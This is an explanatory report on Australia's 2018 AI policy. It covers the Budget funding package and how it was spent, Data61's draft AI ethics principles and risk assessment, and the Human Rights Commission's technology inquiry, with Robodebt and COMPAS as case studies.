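# Australian AI policy in 2018, from the first Budget package to the AI ethics principles

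## The A$29.9 million Budget package of May 2018

The Australian government began developing its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018. On 8 May the Treasurer, Scott Morrison, handed down a Budget with A$29.9 million over four years for AI, part of it for a national AI ethics framework. In July the Australian Human Rights Commission opened a separate inquiry into new technology and human rights. The Commission is an independent statutory body that can hold inquiries and make recommendations but cannot make law. In November 2019 the government published eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles.

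The Department of Industry, Innovation and Science (the Industry Department) led the "measure", the Budget papers' term for a single funded decision. It worked with CSIRO, the national science agency. CSIRO's data and digital research arm, Data61, wrote the draft ethics framework.

In January 2018, four months before the Budget, the government advisory board Innovation and Science Australia set out 30 recommendations in a plan called Australia 2030 and asked the government to give AI priority. Morrison did not mention the plan in his Budget speech, but the journalist James Riley observed in *Budget's nod to ISA 2030 plan* that the Budget papers went some way towards the board's recommendations.

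By then Australians were already arguing about a crude automated system. From 2016 the welfare authorities used a scheme that critics called Robodebt to look for overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits with no earnings, seemed to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The authorities could then demand money the person did not owe, and the person had to disprove the debt. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

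### Where the money went

The full name of the measure was "building Australia's Artificial Intelligence capability to support business", which is a fair description of the spending. Three agencies shared it. The Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Portfolio Budget Statements 2018-19* (2018), which explain to Parliament what each agency will do with its funds, list the shares of the Industry Department and CSIRO. The third share appears in the Department of Education and Training's *Entity Resources and Planned Performance* (2018). In millions of Australian dollars:

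| | 2018-19 | 2019-20 | 2020-21 | 2021-22 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry Department | 5.125 | 9.946 | 7.277 | 3.736 | 26.084 |
| CSIRO | 1.272 | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.208 | 2.295 |
| Education Department | 0.298 | 0.388 | 0.429 | 0.379 | 1.494 |
| All three | 6.695 | 10.739 | 8.116 | 4.323 | 29.873 |

The total rounds to A$29.9 million, or about A$7.5 million a year.

According to a footnote to the Industry Department's table, A$25.0 million of the package, about 84%, was for the Cooperative Research Centres Program (the CRC Program), which gives grants to joint projects of businesses and researchers. The department kept A$584,000 over the four years for its own running costs.

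The CRC Program makes two kinds of grant. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Industry Department's successor, the program can support a Cooperative Research Centre, a long collaboration, for up to ten years, while a CRC Project, or CRC-P, lasts up to three. Tony Peacock, who ran the CRC Association, wrote in First 5000's *CRC budget roundup* (2018) that the A$25 million would buy extra CRC-Ps, just as the government had added CRC-Ps for advanced manufacturing the year before. The largest part of the package was therefore for short industry projects rather than a lasting institution, although some commentators in 2018 thought the government was paying for a new research centre devoted to AI.

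The package added less new money than its A$29.9 million total, because the same Budget cut A$20 million from the CRC Program under the label "Industry Programs – efficiencies". The cuts of A$11 million in 2019-20 and A$9 million in 2020-21 exceeded the AI grants for those years, which were at most A$9.7 million and A$7.2 million. The government also directed A$15 million of the program's funds to Antarctic research.

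Peacock reported that the government's overall commitment to the CRC Program rose from A$709 million to A$731 million over four years, partly because a cut dating from 2014 had ended. But that A$22 million increase is less than the A$25 million for AI. Unless the A$731 million excludes the AI grants, which seems unlikely, the program had slightly less to spend on everything else than before. The measure therefore largely changed what an existing program paid for.

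### The rest of the list

That left A$4.9 million for the government's other promises: a technology roadmap, a standards framework, an ethics framework, PhD scholarships and learning in schools.

The technology roadmap was intended to support planning for future investment, so that Australia could improve its expertise and stay competitive, according to the government's explanation quoted in Gizmodo Australia (2018). The standards framework concerned technical standards, the agreed specifications that let a buyer compare different companies' systems or check how a system was tested. The ethics framework was to set out how to develop and use AI responsibly. According to the Budget papers, quoted in Computerworld (2018), the three together would help identify opportunities and "support the responsible development of these technologies".

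A framework that guides or supports AI development is not binding, and the government had not promised a law. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, nevertheless took the announcement as a sign of more regulation to come.

The scholarships and the school learning were both meant to fill gaps in skills. The Education Department's A$1.5 million was for schools, and its table lists the measure under the same program as school chaplains and language lessons for preschoolers. About a fifth of the money, A$314,000, was for the department's own costs. The remaining A$1.2 million was spread over four years and about 9,500 schools, or around A$125 a school for the whole period. That could not have been expected to fund much beyond shared teaching materials or a few pilots.

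*AI Phd Scholarships* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, records A$1.4 million for PhD scholarships through Data61. It places them under an "Artificial Intelligence Capability Fund", which is not the name used in the 2018 Budget papers, though the purpose and agency match.

The Budget tables do not list a separate amount for the ethics framework, but subtraction gives an upper limit. Excluding the CRC grants and the Education Department's share leaves A$3.4 million. If the scholarships belong to the same measure, about A$2.0 million remains for the ethics framework, the technology roadmap, the standards work and some administration. The framework would then have received less than 7% of the package, and probably a good deal less.

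No separate price has turned up in government contracts or in Senate Estimates, the hearings where senators question officials about spending, though one may still exist there. More than half of CSIRO's share fell in the first year, which would be consistent with the agency having documents to write quickly.

The Industry Department's footnote puts the whole A$25.0 million in the CRC Program. The Australian Academy of Science's *Good outcomes for science in Budget 2018* (2018) is less precise, describing an A$25 million research initiative that included the CRC grants, the roadmap and the ethics framework, the last two led by Data61. The ethics framework later became the best-known part of the package, but it accounted for very little of the spending.

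Data61, which wrote the government's draft on AI ethics, had been a contractor on the country's most disputed automated system. It worked for the Department of Human Services on the system behind Robodebt and received nearly A$150,000 over three contracts, according to Riley in *Data61's RoboDebt work revealed*. The contracts were small and do not show that Data61 designed income averaging.

### Was it enough?

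Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that it would be "ungrateful" to call the A$29.9 million useless, but that a government serious about competing would have to follow it with "some serious cash". He named South Korea, the United Kingdom, France, India and China as countries that had recently put in far more.

The figures support him, even after some allowance for differences in how governments count spending. In March 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised €1.5 billion of public money for AI by 2022. That is about €300 million a year, compared with less than €5 million a year in the Australian measure, so France planned to spend some sixty times as much with under three times the population. In April the British government announced an AI "sector deal" of nearly £1 billion over several years, but that total mixed new public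 money with existing budgets and company contributions. India is harder to compare because AI was only one of the technologies the finance minister had in mind when the country doubled the allocation for its Digital India program to 30.73 billion rupees for 2018-19 alone, as Choudhury (2018) reported in *Budget 2018*.

The A$29.9 million did not include other public money that universities and CSIRO had for AI research. A full comparison would have to add that money, which would narrow the sixtyfold gap, but closing it would take a great deal of uncounted funding.

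Industry responded more favourably. Mike Lord, a vice president at the software company OpenText, told the same magazine that more investment would bring more opportunities, but he called the Budget "a strong step in the right direction". FinTech Australia, which represents financial technology companies, thanked the government for investing in AI and blockchain but focused mostly on the rules for open banking, according to Finextra's *2018-19 Budget steady for Australian fintech* (2018). The president of the Australian Computer Society, Yohan Ramasundara, also welcomed the Budget, and told Information Age (2018) that the country needed to do more on digital skills. Trade groups usually welcome funding for their industries, so these responses are not strong evidence that the sum was adequate.

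The government presented the AI money as part of a much larger investment. The Australian Treasury's *Stronger growth to create more jobs* (2018) listed AI research alongside supercomputers, satellite imagery and a space agency in an investment of around A$2.4 billion in public technology infrastructure. AI accounted for a little over 1% of that. iTnews' *Govt earmarks $2.4bn for tech infrastructure* (2018) counted only about A$400 million in the projects Morrison had named. Most of the difference is probably the A$1.9 billion for national research infrastructure, which the government planned to spend over twelve years. The new space agency is a fairer comparison, since it received A$26.0 million over four years and the government was treating AI as a promising niche of about that size.

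### Was it the first?

Australia had publicly funded AI research before this package. The federal government founded National ICT Australia, a research centre with large machine learning groups, in 2002, and CSIRO absorbed it in the mid-2010s to create Data61. The CRC Program already supported related work through a digital health research centre, which opened a month before the Budget, as CIO's *Budget 2018* (2018) noted. The Australian Research Council funded university research. Simon Birmingham, education minister until August 2018, described one example, an A$5 million hub at Griffith University that would use machine vision and machine learning to raise farm production.

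The May 2018 Budget measure seems to have been new in treating AI as a field in its own right and in combining ethics with research. The 2021–22 Budget later funded what the government called Australia's first AI Action Plan, which was meant to help businesses adopt AI and to support new AI projects, according to LabOnline's *Budget 2021–2022* (2021).

### What came of it

The documents were all published. CSIRO and the Industry Department released the discussion paper on AI ethics in April 2019. Data61 published the technology roadmap that November, with a foreword in which CSIRO referred to the discussion paper. Hundreds of people had attended workshops for the roadmap in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth. The roadmap advised Australia to specialise in three areas of existing strength: natural resources and the environment; health, ageing and disability; and cities, towns and infrastructure.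 Walsh was among the experts CSIRO listed, and he held a position at Data61 as well as his university chair, so his complaint about the money in 2018 was informed but did not come from a complete outsider.

The standards framework also became a roadmap, which Standards Australia, the national standards body, published in March 2020 as *Making Australia's Voice Heard*. International committees write most of the technical standards for AI, and Australia mostly buys its AI systems from abroad. *Making Australia's Voice Heard* argues that Australia would have to send more people to those committees if it wanted a say in the standards.

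It is much harder to find out what the government got for the A$25 million in grants, five-sixths of the measure, than for the A$2 million or so it spent on documents. The Budget tables named no projects for the grants, and Peacock wrote before any of the money had gone out. Which AI projects eventually received it, and what they produced, remains unclear. Science and Technology Australia, which represents scientists, expected a forthcoming study by the Australian Council of Learned Academies to inform the research, but it is also unclear whether the study changed any funding decision.

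### The same channel in 2026

Eight years later the government turned to the CRC Program again. The May 2026 Budget contained up to A$70 million for an "AI Accelerator". *AI Accelerator initiative and Digital ID development win big* (Pollock, 2026) reported that the government had already announced a first part, worth up to A$20 million, in March. All of the funding runs through the CRC Program, with up to A$20 million for CRC-Ps in round 19 of that scheme and about A$50 million for full centres in round 28 of their grants, which opens in 2027.

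The A$70 million is 2.8 times the A$25 million that the CRC Program received for AI in 2018, before adjusting for inflation. The increase comes entirely from the larger grants, since short projects receive only A$20 million. The other A$50 million is for at least one new AI research centre, which Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, said would drive commercialisation. Some commentators mistakenly thought Australia had already funded such a centre in 2018.

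The favoured industries have hardly changed since 2018, when they were digital health, digital agriculture, energy, mining and cybersecurity. The 2026 project round is for work in healthcare, agriculture, resources and energy, and advanced manufacturing.

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, called the A$70 million "welcome but modest" in its *Federal Budget Analysis 2026/27* (2026). It compared the Budget with larger programs in Britain and India, much as Walsh had done, and objected that the government treats AI mainly as a tool for productivity and does too little to build the technology in Australia. It also pointed out that a company can get the money only by joining a consortium with researchers and meeting the CRC Program's rules. The AIIA wants a separate fund for AI infrastructure instead, and its members would be among the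 obvious beneficiaries.

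## Data61's draft AI ethics framework

The ethics framework promised in the Budget first appeared as a 76-page discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019). It proposed eight principles for organisations that build or use AI, nine kinds of tools for applying the principles, and a sample risk assessment.

The Industry Department commissioned and funded the draft framework. Data61's Insight team led the work, according to CSIRO's *Artificial Intelligence*, and a steering committee of experts from industry, government and community organisations guided it. The team usually worked on scenario planning and long-term trends, so the paper reads as a broad survey with practical suggestions rather than a work of moral philosophy.

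During 2018 the team held workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth, and in September it gathered more views at Data61's conference in Brisbane. The workshops drew 91 people, all by invitation. Of these, 30% came from Melbourne, 28% from Sydney, 24% from Brisbane and 18% from Perth. About 62% were from industry, 22% from universities and 16% from government. Community organisations had seats on the steering committee, but the attendance figures have no category for them or for people harmed by automated systems.

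Each workshop had two discussion sessions. The first covered Australia's biggest opportunities in AI and what might help or hinder its adoption, and the second covered risks. Given the guest list and this agenda, it is unsurprising that participants asked for more skilled workers, more collaboration and well-chosen investment, and that some warned against over-regulation.

Four experts reviewed the draft. Toby Walsh had ties to Data61, but the other three came from outside it: Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales; Julian Savulescu, a philosopher at Oxford and Monash; and Cecilia Etulain of the Alfred Hospital in Melbourne.

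The government released the paper on 5 April 2019 and took public responses until 31 May. Karen Andrews, by then the minister for industry, science and technology, wanted principles and practical measures to guide organisations. She said in *Seeking feedback on ethics of artificial intelligence* that the government would develop them from the paper and the responses. Computerworld noted that Google had confirmed the day before the release that it was closing its own AI ethics board after a week.

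### From cases to principles

In *Artificial intelligence in Australia needs to get ethical*, Schleiger and Hajkowicz (2019) wrote that they and their colleagues had studied cases from around the world where things had gone wrong, looked at how others were responding, and then identified eight principles from the issues they found. Their survey of other frameworks was not systematic. The team chose documents for their impact and visibility, ranging from the European Commission's draft guidelines to Google's company principles.

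This method keeps the principles tied to real harms, but it does not settle conflicts between them. For example, a case can show why privacy matters without showing how much privacy to give up for a better medical test. The method also depends heavily on which cases the team picked, and the paper's summary features three.

The first is from Australia, where in 2016 the federal government put a large set of Medicare and prescription records on its public data site after removing the details that identified patients. The records still contained facts about each person's treatment, so someone who knew from elsewhere that a woman gave birth in a certain month and had a knee operation two years later might find that only one record fit. Researchers showed that they could identify people this way, and the government took the data down.

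The researchers did not need AI to re-identify the data. Dawson and colleagues included the case because software that finds patterns makes this kind of matching easier, so data that seem anonymous today may not stay that way. They also mentioned a 2016 bill that would make it a crime to re-identify published government data. The University of Melbourne's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that the bill could deter the researchers who find such flaws without stopping anyone malicious.

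In the second case, the school district in Houston, Texas, used a company's software to judge teachers by their students' test scores over time. The district dismissed teachers whom the software rated as ineffective. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so the teachers could not check their scores, and their union sued. Judge Stephen Smith observed that the scores might be wrong for any number of reasons, from data-entry mistakes to faulty code. The district settled and stopped using the software. Dawson and colleagues drew on this case for the principles of fairness, transparency, contestability and accountability. They pointed to British law as one remedy, which gives people subject to a fully automated decision a month to ask for a new one.

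The third and hardest case is COMPAS, software that many American courts use to advise judges on sentencing and probation. It uses the answers to 137 questions to score a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating and then not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at equal rates.

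Both claims can be true at once, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 60% of those with a high score reoffend, and 20% of those with a low score do. In the first group, 60 people have high scores. Of the 56 who never reoffend, 24 (43%) had a high score. In the second group, only 20 people have high scores. Of the 72 who never reoffend, 8 (11%) had a high score. A given score indicates the same risk in both groups, yet people who never reoffend are almost four times as likely to get a high score in the first group. As long as the two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair in both senses.

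Dawson and colleagues recognised that some mathematical measures of fairness contradict each other and that trade-offs will sometimes be necessary. They also pointed out that a company's internal review may miss a problem if the reviewers share the designers' idea of fairness. But they did not say which idea an Australian court or agency should adopt.

### The missing Australian case

Australia's Robodebt welfare debt scheme affected at least 200,000 people between November 2016 and March 2017, according to *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of a 2017 Senate committee report. The welfare authorities were sending about 20,000 letters a week. People who managed to get a review often had their debts reduced or cancelled, and one pensioner's debt fell from A$7,000 to zero.

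Dawson and colleagues never name Robodebt, although their definition of AI includes simple automated decision systems. They also quote the section of social security law under which a computer's decision counts as the decision of the department's head. After describing the Houston case, they predict that similar cases "will likely emerge in Australia in future", but one, Robodebt, had emerged more than two years earlier.

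The paper's bibliography lists the Senate report as reference 15, under the official name of the inquiry. But Dawson and colleagues cite it as a source for the Houston case and attribute it to the "US Senate". This looks like a slip, perhaps left over from a draft that discussed Robodebt, though that is a guess. The published paper doesn't discuss Robodebt, and its main example of an unaccountable automated decision is the one from Texas. Data61 had worked on the Robodebt system as a contractor, and a government department was paying for the paper. Either fact could explain the omission, but there is no evidence that either does.

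### The eight draft principles

Dawson and colleagues call the principles goals that define whether an AI system is operating ethically. In the order of the paper, they require the following:

1. Generates net-benefits: the system's benefits for people must exceed its costs.
2. Do no harm: nobody may design a civilian system to harm or deceive people, and those who put it into use should keep any bad effects to a minimum.
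3. Regulatory and legal compliance: the system must comply with all relevant international obligations and with federal, state and local law.
4. Privacy protection: the system must keep people's private data confidential and prevent breaches that could cause harm, including financial, professional and psychological harm.
5. Fairness: the system must not lead to unfair discrimination against individuals, communities or groups, and developers must take particular care that the training data are free from bias.
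6. Transparency and explainability: people must know when an algorithm is being used that affects them, and what information it uses.
7. Contestability: an affected person must have an efficient way to challenge the use or output of an algorithm.
8. Accountability: the people and organisations responsible for an algorithm should be identifiable and should answer for its effects.

Some of the principles require less than their titles suggest. "Do no harm" bans harmful intentions but only requires harmful results to be kept low. Under the sixth principle, a person refused a bank loan would learn that the software had used her income and postcode, but not why it turned her down. The third principle adds nothing to what the law already requires. The fourth relies on the term "private data", which is narrower than the personal information that privacy law covers, as Salinger Privacy (2019) pointed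 out.

The fairness principle fits poorly with the paper's best example. It directs developers to the training data, but ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what counts as a fair result, and cleaner data would not have settled that disagreement.

The net-benefit principle leaves open how to weigh a small gain for many people against a serious loss for a few. It is also the only one of the eight that the summary does not link to any of its three featured cases.

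The paper words its last two principles differently in the summary and in chapter 7, which sets out the framework in full. Under the summary, a person can challenge an algorithm whenever it "impacts" them, but under chapter 7 it must "significantly" impact them. Under the summary, people are also accountable for an algorithm's effects "even if the impacts are unintended", a phrase missing from chapter 7.

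The first change is defensible, since few people need an appeals process for a film recommendation, although someone would have to decide what counts as significant. The second matters more because an organisation could read the shorter version as excusing unintended harm. Hardly anyone sets out to build an unfair system, so most of the harm that AI does is unintended. Dawson and colleagues do not explain either difference, which suggests careless editing rather than a change of policy. Schleiger and Hajkowicz used the stricter wording of the summary when they presented the principles to the public in May 2019.

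### The toolkit and the risk assessment

Schleiger and Hajkowicz admitted that principles "can only go so far". The paper therefore adds a toolkit of nine parts. An organisation could use six of them on its own:

- impact assessments, which set out in advance whom a system might hurt and how to prevent it, in a form that others can audit
- reviews by specialists inside or outside the organisation
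- risk assessments, which sort systems by how dangerous they are
- regular monitoring for accuracy and fairness, and for whether the system's original purpose still makes sense
- recourse mechanisms, meaning ways to appeal
- consultation with the public or with experts

The other three tools, which need backing from an industry or a government, are best practice guidelines, industry standards with training and possibly certification, and collaboration between businesses and universities. In discussing standards, Dawson and colleagues observed that data scientists, unlike electricians and plumbers, had no agreed accreditation, and they mentioned a proposal by the Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, for voluntary certification of ethical AI. They did not say who should pay for any of the tools, or what should happen to an organisation that used none of them.

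The sample risk assessment is the most concrete part of the paper. The assessor grades a system on several factors, uses the grades to judge how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, and looks up the combination in a grid. The grid gives a risk level of low, moderate, high or extreme, and the paper lists suitable precautions for every level except extreme.

Dawson and colleagues did not work through an example. Robodebt makes a good one, and it would get roughly these grades:

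| Factor | Robodebt in 2016–17 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Uses a major database of private records | Critical |
| Fairness | Affects the rights of a large population | Critical |
| Physical harm | Controls no equipment | Insignificant |
| Contestability | Wide public use, too few staff to help | Major |
| Accountability | The law makes the department's head responsible | Insignificant |
| Legal compliance | No court had approved income averaging | Minor to major |
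| Transparency | A simple calculation with known inputs | Insignificant |
| Number of people | Many people across the country | Major |

The first five factors describe the consequences of a failure, and legal compliance and transparency represent its likelihood. The paper does not explain how to combine the grades. A cautious assessor would take the worst consequence, which is critical. In the grid, a critical consequence means a high risk if the harm is rare and an extreme risk if it is any more likely. For extreme risks, the paper lists no precautions, only the words "Unacceptable risk". An agency that had applied the test honestly in 2016 should not have launched Robodebt.

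The test correctly rates Robodebt as unacceptable, but for the wrong reasons. Robodebt's main fault was producing wrong debts, and none of the test's factors covers how often a system makes mistakes. Income averaging gets the best possible grade for transparency because anyone can follow the calculation. Hospital software that learns from a large database of health records would also get a critical grade for privacy and be unacceptable unless harm was rare, although Dawson and colleagues praise medical AI throughout the paper.

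The assessment also has smaller defects. Its grid has a column for moderate consequences, but no factor can receive a moderate grade. The two likelihood factors run from "insignificant" to "critical" while the grid runs from "rare" to "almost certain", so the assessor has to guess how to convert one into the other. Several grades also depend on whether people consented or can opt out, which is of little help in assessing a welfare debt. Dawson and colleagues called the assessment "just one example framework" and asked readers for better ideas. It would be useful as a checklist for a first meeting, but two honest assessors could easily reach different results.

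### Why guidance and not law

The paper covers only civilian, "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform a specific function. Dawson and colleagues left out general AI, comparable to human intelligence across many fields, because they did not think it was likely by 2030. Their summary calls it unlikely "in the coming few decades". By late 2026 a single general-purpose model could write large programs, prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades and carry out research tasks on its own. The forecast for 2030 already looked doubtful, and a framework for single-purpose systems no longer described the most important ones.

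Dawson and colleagues wrote that their principles could become the groundwork for codes or laws but were "intended as a guide only", and that an ethical framework alone would not make AI safe. They left any legal reform to the responsible bodies in each field and noted that the Commission was looking at human rights separately.

The draft framework rejected both over-regulation and a laissez-faire approach. It argued that doing nothing would be bad for developers as well as the public, because a company without clear rules is more likely to make mistakes and to be blamed if the public turns against AI. It also suggested that Australia might gain a competitive advantage from AI that people trusted.

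Data61's draft framework made two main arguments against heavy regulation. One was that slow-moving rules had already held back AI that might save lives. Its only source for this was a BBC report headed "Google DeepMind NHS app test broke UK privacy law". That report is weak evidence that the law was too slow, because it concerns a hospital project that broke the existing law.

The other argument came from people consulted on the framework, many of whom feared that over-regulation would drive innovation offshore. They feared small Australian companies would suffer most, while multinationals could afford the lawyers. This worry is reasonable for rules about developing AI, because a start-up can move to Singapore, but much less so for rules about using it. A bank or welfare agency that makes decisions about Australians still has to deal with them in Australia, and much of the software it uses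 comes from overseas anyway.

Dawson and colleagues wanted firm regulation of self-driving cars, partly because of research into what buyers want. Most people in that research approved of cars that would minimise total deaths in a crash, and hoped others would buy them, but preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers at all costs. Manufacturers will build what buyers want, so the safer arrangement for everyone would probably come about only through regulation. The same logic applies wherever the customer for an AI system is not the person it might harm. The Houston school district chose the software that rated its teachers, and courts chose COMPAS, so neither the teachers nor the defendants could switch to a different system.

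## The Human Rights and Technology project

While Data61 was preparing its draft, the Commission was considering what the law should do when technology threatens people's rights. Edward Santow, the Human Rights Commissioner, launched the Human Rights and Technology project at a conference in Sydney on 24 July 2018. About 450 people attended, according to *Technology and Human Rights* (2018), an account by CFNHRI, a forum of human rights institutions from Commonwealth countries. Speakers included the Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, and people from Microsoft, Salesforce and the Center for Humane Technology.

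Four major partners contributed expertise and some resources to the project: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). The World Economic Forum, the government's Digital Transformation Agency and Data61 also supported it. Toby Walsh, who reviewed Data61's draft, sat on the Australian Human Rights Commission's expert group alongside Finkel. The Commission kept sole responsibility for what it published. At the conference Santow released the Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper*, which Herbert Smith Freehills had designed and published.

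### Starting from rights

The Commission did not think Australia needed new standards for new technology, because it had already signed treaties that promise privacy, equal treatment, a fair trial and other rights. The project had to identify which technologies threatened or could advance those rights, and then how law, oversight and design should respond. Often the same technology does both, as with a 3-D printer, which can make an artificial limb or a gun.

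The treaties require governments not to breach rights themselves, to protect people from breaches by others, and to take active steps to ensure that people can exercise their rights. A government is responsible for its own conduct if police scan faces in a crowd, and it must consider whether its laws protect customers if a shop does the same.

The Australian Human Rights Commission described this approach as similar to an ethical one but more practical. It cited a British research project that found that ethical frameworks generally do not set out who owes a duty to whom, or cover everything from preventing harm to repairing it. The same was true of Data61's draft, which did not make anyone responsible for enforcing its principles.

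The rights approach has its own weakness because Australia has no federal bill of rights. UN bodies can find that Australia has broken a treaty, but their findings are generally unenforceable, so a person who wants a remedy in an Australian court usually needs to rely on an Australian law. Federal statutes ban discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and disability, and the Privacy Act covers some aspects of privacy. In 2018 only Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory had a general human rights statute. The Commission could therefore cite rights that Australia had accepted decades earlier, but people could not sue to enforce many of them.

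### Automated decisions and accessible technology

The Commission asked the public ten questions, of which four were general, three concerned AI-informed decision-making and three concerned access for people with disability. Its definition of AI-informed decision-making ranged from a person weighing an AI system's output alongside other factors to a system deciding almost alone. On these decisions, it asked how well they protect rights now, how the law should protect those rights, and what else might help. The other possibilities included a new lead organisation, industry self-regulation and "regulation by design", which means building protections into a system from the start.

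The Commission's main example was COMPAS, the American risk-scoring software that Data61 also discussed. The Commission was more interested in whether a defendant could get a fair hearing than in competing measures of fairness. In 2016 a defendant in Wisconsin argued that a court had violated his right to due process by using his COMPAS score, because the software's developer kept the algorithm secret and he could not challenge its scientific validity. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him. The sentencing judge had also relied on other factors, so the score had not determined the sentence. But the Supreme Court cautioned judges that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals.

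If an Australian court wanted to buy the same software, the rights at stake would be equal treatment and a fair trial, both in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Secrecy would threaten these rights because a defendant who cannot see how the software uses more than a hundred factors may be unable to prove discrimination. Discrimination against many people could also go unnoticed. Parliament could bar any score that a defendant cannot test. It could also have an independent body check the results across thousands of cases, or require tests for bias before any court uses the software. These steps would not settle which measure of fairness is right, but they would give defendants specific protections to demand.

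The Commission used the example of an imaginary judge who sentences young people more harshly than adults to explain its interest in design. The justice system could correct each sentence, but it would be better to remove the judge, and better still never to have appointed someone with that prejudice. The argument is stronger for software, because a biased lending system might refuse thousands of people before anyone has enough cases to see the pattern, and some of them will have lost a house by then.

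The Commission asked what barriers people with disability faced in using technology, what the government should change, and how to encourage companies to design products that everyone can use. About 18% of Australians had a disability. An app that describes objects aloud can make a blind person more independent, but the same person can be unable to use a touchscreen with no buttons. The Commission doubted that law alone would make technology accessible, since critics said the United States had very strong rules on online access but enforced them poorly.

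The Public Interest Advocacy Centre's *Submission to Australian Human Rights Commission Human Rights and Technology Consultation* (2018) describes the case of Gisele Mesnage, whom the centre, a non-profit legal practice in Sydney, had represented. Mesnage used screen-reading software to buy groceries from the supermarket chain Coles. From 2008, upgrades to the Coles website made it almost impossible for her to use, and in 2015 she brought a discrimination claim. Checking a website's accessibility once before launch is not enough, because a site that passes can fail after an upgrade.

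### What the submissions wanted

The centre's most striking evidence concerned the Suspect Targeting Management Plan, under which New South Wales police assessed people as high, medium or low risk. Police regularly visited their targets' homes and used their powers to stop them, search them and move them on. The criteria were not public. Police never told many of the targets that they were on the list, and there was no formal way to challenge it.

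The centre had helped to obtain figures for ten police commands, which listed 213 targets. Nearly half were young people and 44% were Aboriginal. The police commissioner then released statewide figures. About 55% of some 1,800 targets were Indigenous, though Indigenous people make up only a few per cent of the state's population. The youngest target was nine, below the age of criminal responsibility. The gap between the Indigenous shares of targets and population does not prove that the criteria were discriminatory, but nobody outside the police could check them.

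The Public Interest Advocacy Centre acknowledged that the plan apparently used no AI. The case is still useful because secrecy and the lack of an appeal caused the harm without any advanced technology. The centre worried that AI would make similar decisions look more objective. It wanted police to publish the policy, tell people why they were on the list, and monitor the effect on different groups. In 2023, after an investigation by the state's police watchdog, the police stopped using the plan on children.

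The Australian Privacy Foundation, Queensland Council for Civil Liberties and Electronic Frontiers Australia focused on gaps in the law. Their joint *Submission to the Human Rights and Technology Project* (2018) recommended first an enforceable federal charter of rights, and second a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy. The Privacy Act exempted most businesses with a turnover under A$3 million, as well as political organisations and the intelligence agencies. Between 1988 and 2015, the privacy commissioners made only ten determinations awarding compensation. The groups also cited Robodebt as evidence that Australia had few controls on automated decisions.

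They were right that the Commission's method needed enforceable law behind it. But charters mostly bind public bodies, so even with a charter, a person with a complaint about a bank or a social media company would still have needed better privacy and discrimination law. *Inquiry into Australia's Human Rights Framework* (2023), by Digital Rights Watch and Electronic Frontiers Australia, shows that the campaign for a charter was still going five years later. A parliamentary committee recommended a federal human rights act in 2024, but the government has not introduced one.

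UTS, the project's only academic partner, had less faith in regulation. Its submission, *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), accepted human rights as the best framework but argued that technology moves too fast for regulators to deal with problems in time. The most serious effects may also be unintended and slow to appear, so a law aimed at known harms will miss them. UTS wanted designers to work with ethicists and vulnerable groups while they were still designing a product. This would help with honest mistakes but do little about an organisation that benefits from a harmful system. UTS seems to have recognised this limit, because it also proposed a new regulatory body, a Technology Assessment Office.

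### From a white paper to 38 recommendations

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Input Paper* (2018), written in August for a study by the Australian Council of Learned Academies, has a section on a "responsible innovation organisation". In January 2019 the Commission and the World Economic Forum published a white paper on whether Australia needed such an organisation to lead on AI, and how it should work.

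Some respondents wanted regulation to do more than prevent harm. Walter, Kemka and colleagues, in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that it should also help new companies compete globally and encourage AI that creates jobs. A single body with all these aims would have to choose between them whenever a promising company had a risky product. The Commission eventually chose a body concerned with safety, and Mellis, Fairweather and colleagues (2020), in *Human Rights in a robot world*, listed an AI Safety Commissioner among the main proposals in the Commission's discussion paper.

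The Commission's discussion paper was due in early 2019 but came out in December, a month after the government published its AI Ethics Principles. It had 232 pages and 29 proposals, according to Biometric Update's *Australian Commission calls for partial facial biometrics moratorium*. The Commission narrowed its definition of AI-informed decision-making to cases where AI materially assists a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, which would probably include refusing them a loan. The Castan Centre's *Submission to the Human Rights Commission Discussion Paper* (2020) traced some of this wording to European data protection law.

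The most contentious proposal was a legal moratorium on facial recognition in decisions of that kind until Australia had proper rules for it. iTnews' *Human Rights Commission wants moratorium on expanding facial recognition* reported that the Commission thought the technology unreliable, especially for people of colour. One of the project's partners, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2020), as the firm is now called, publicly questioned moratoriums as a short-term, "default" reaction to new technology. The objection has some force, since a pause can drag on if nobody writes the rules, but without one, organisations can build systems and habits that are hard to undo with later rules. The Commission kept the moratorium in its final report, which suggests that its partners did not dictate its conclusions.

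The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* (2020) supported the Commission's general direction but asked for clearer definitions and warned of side effects on research. In a joint response, Liberty Victoria's *Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper*, five civil liberties groups complained that the Commission had not addressed earlier recommendations, including on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves.

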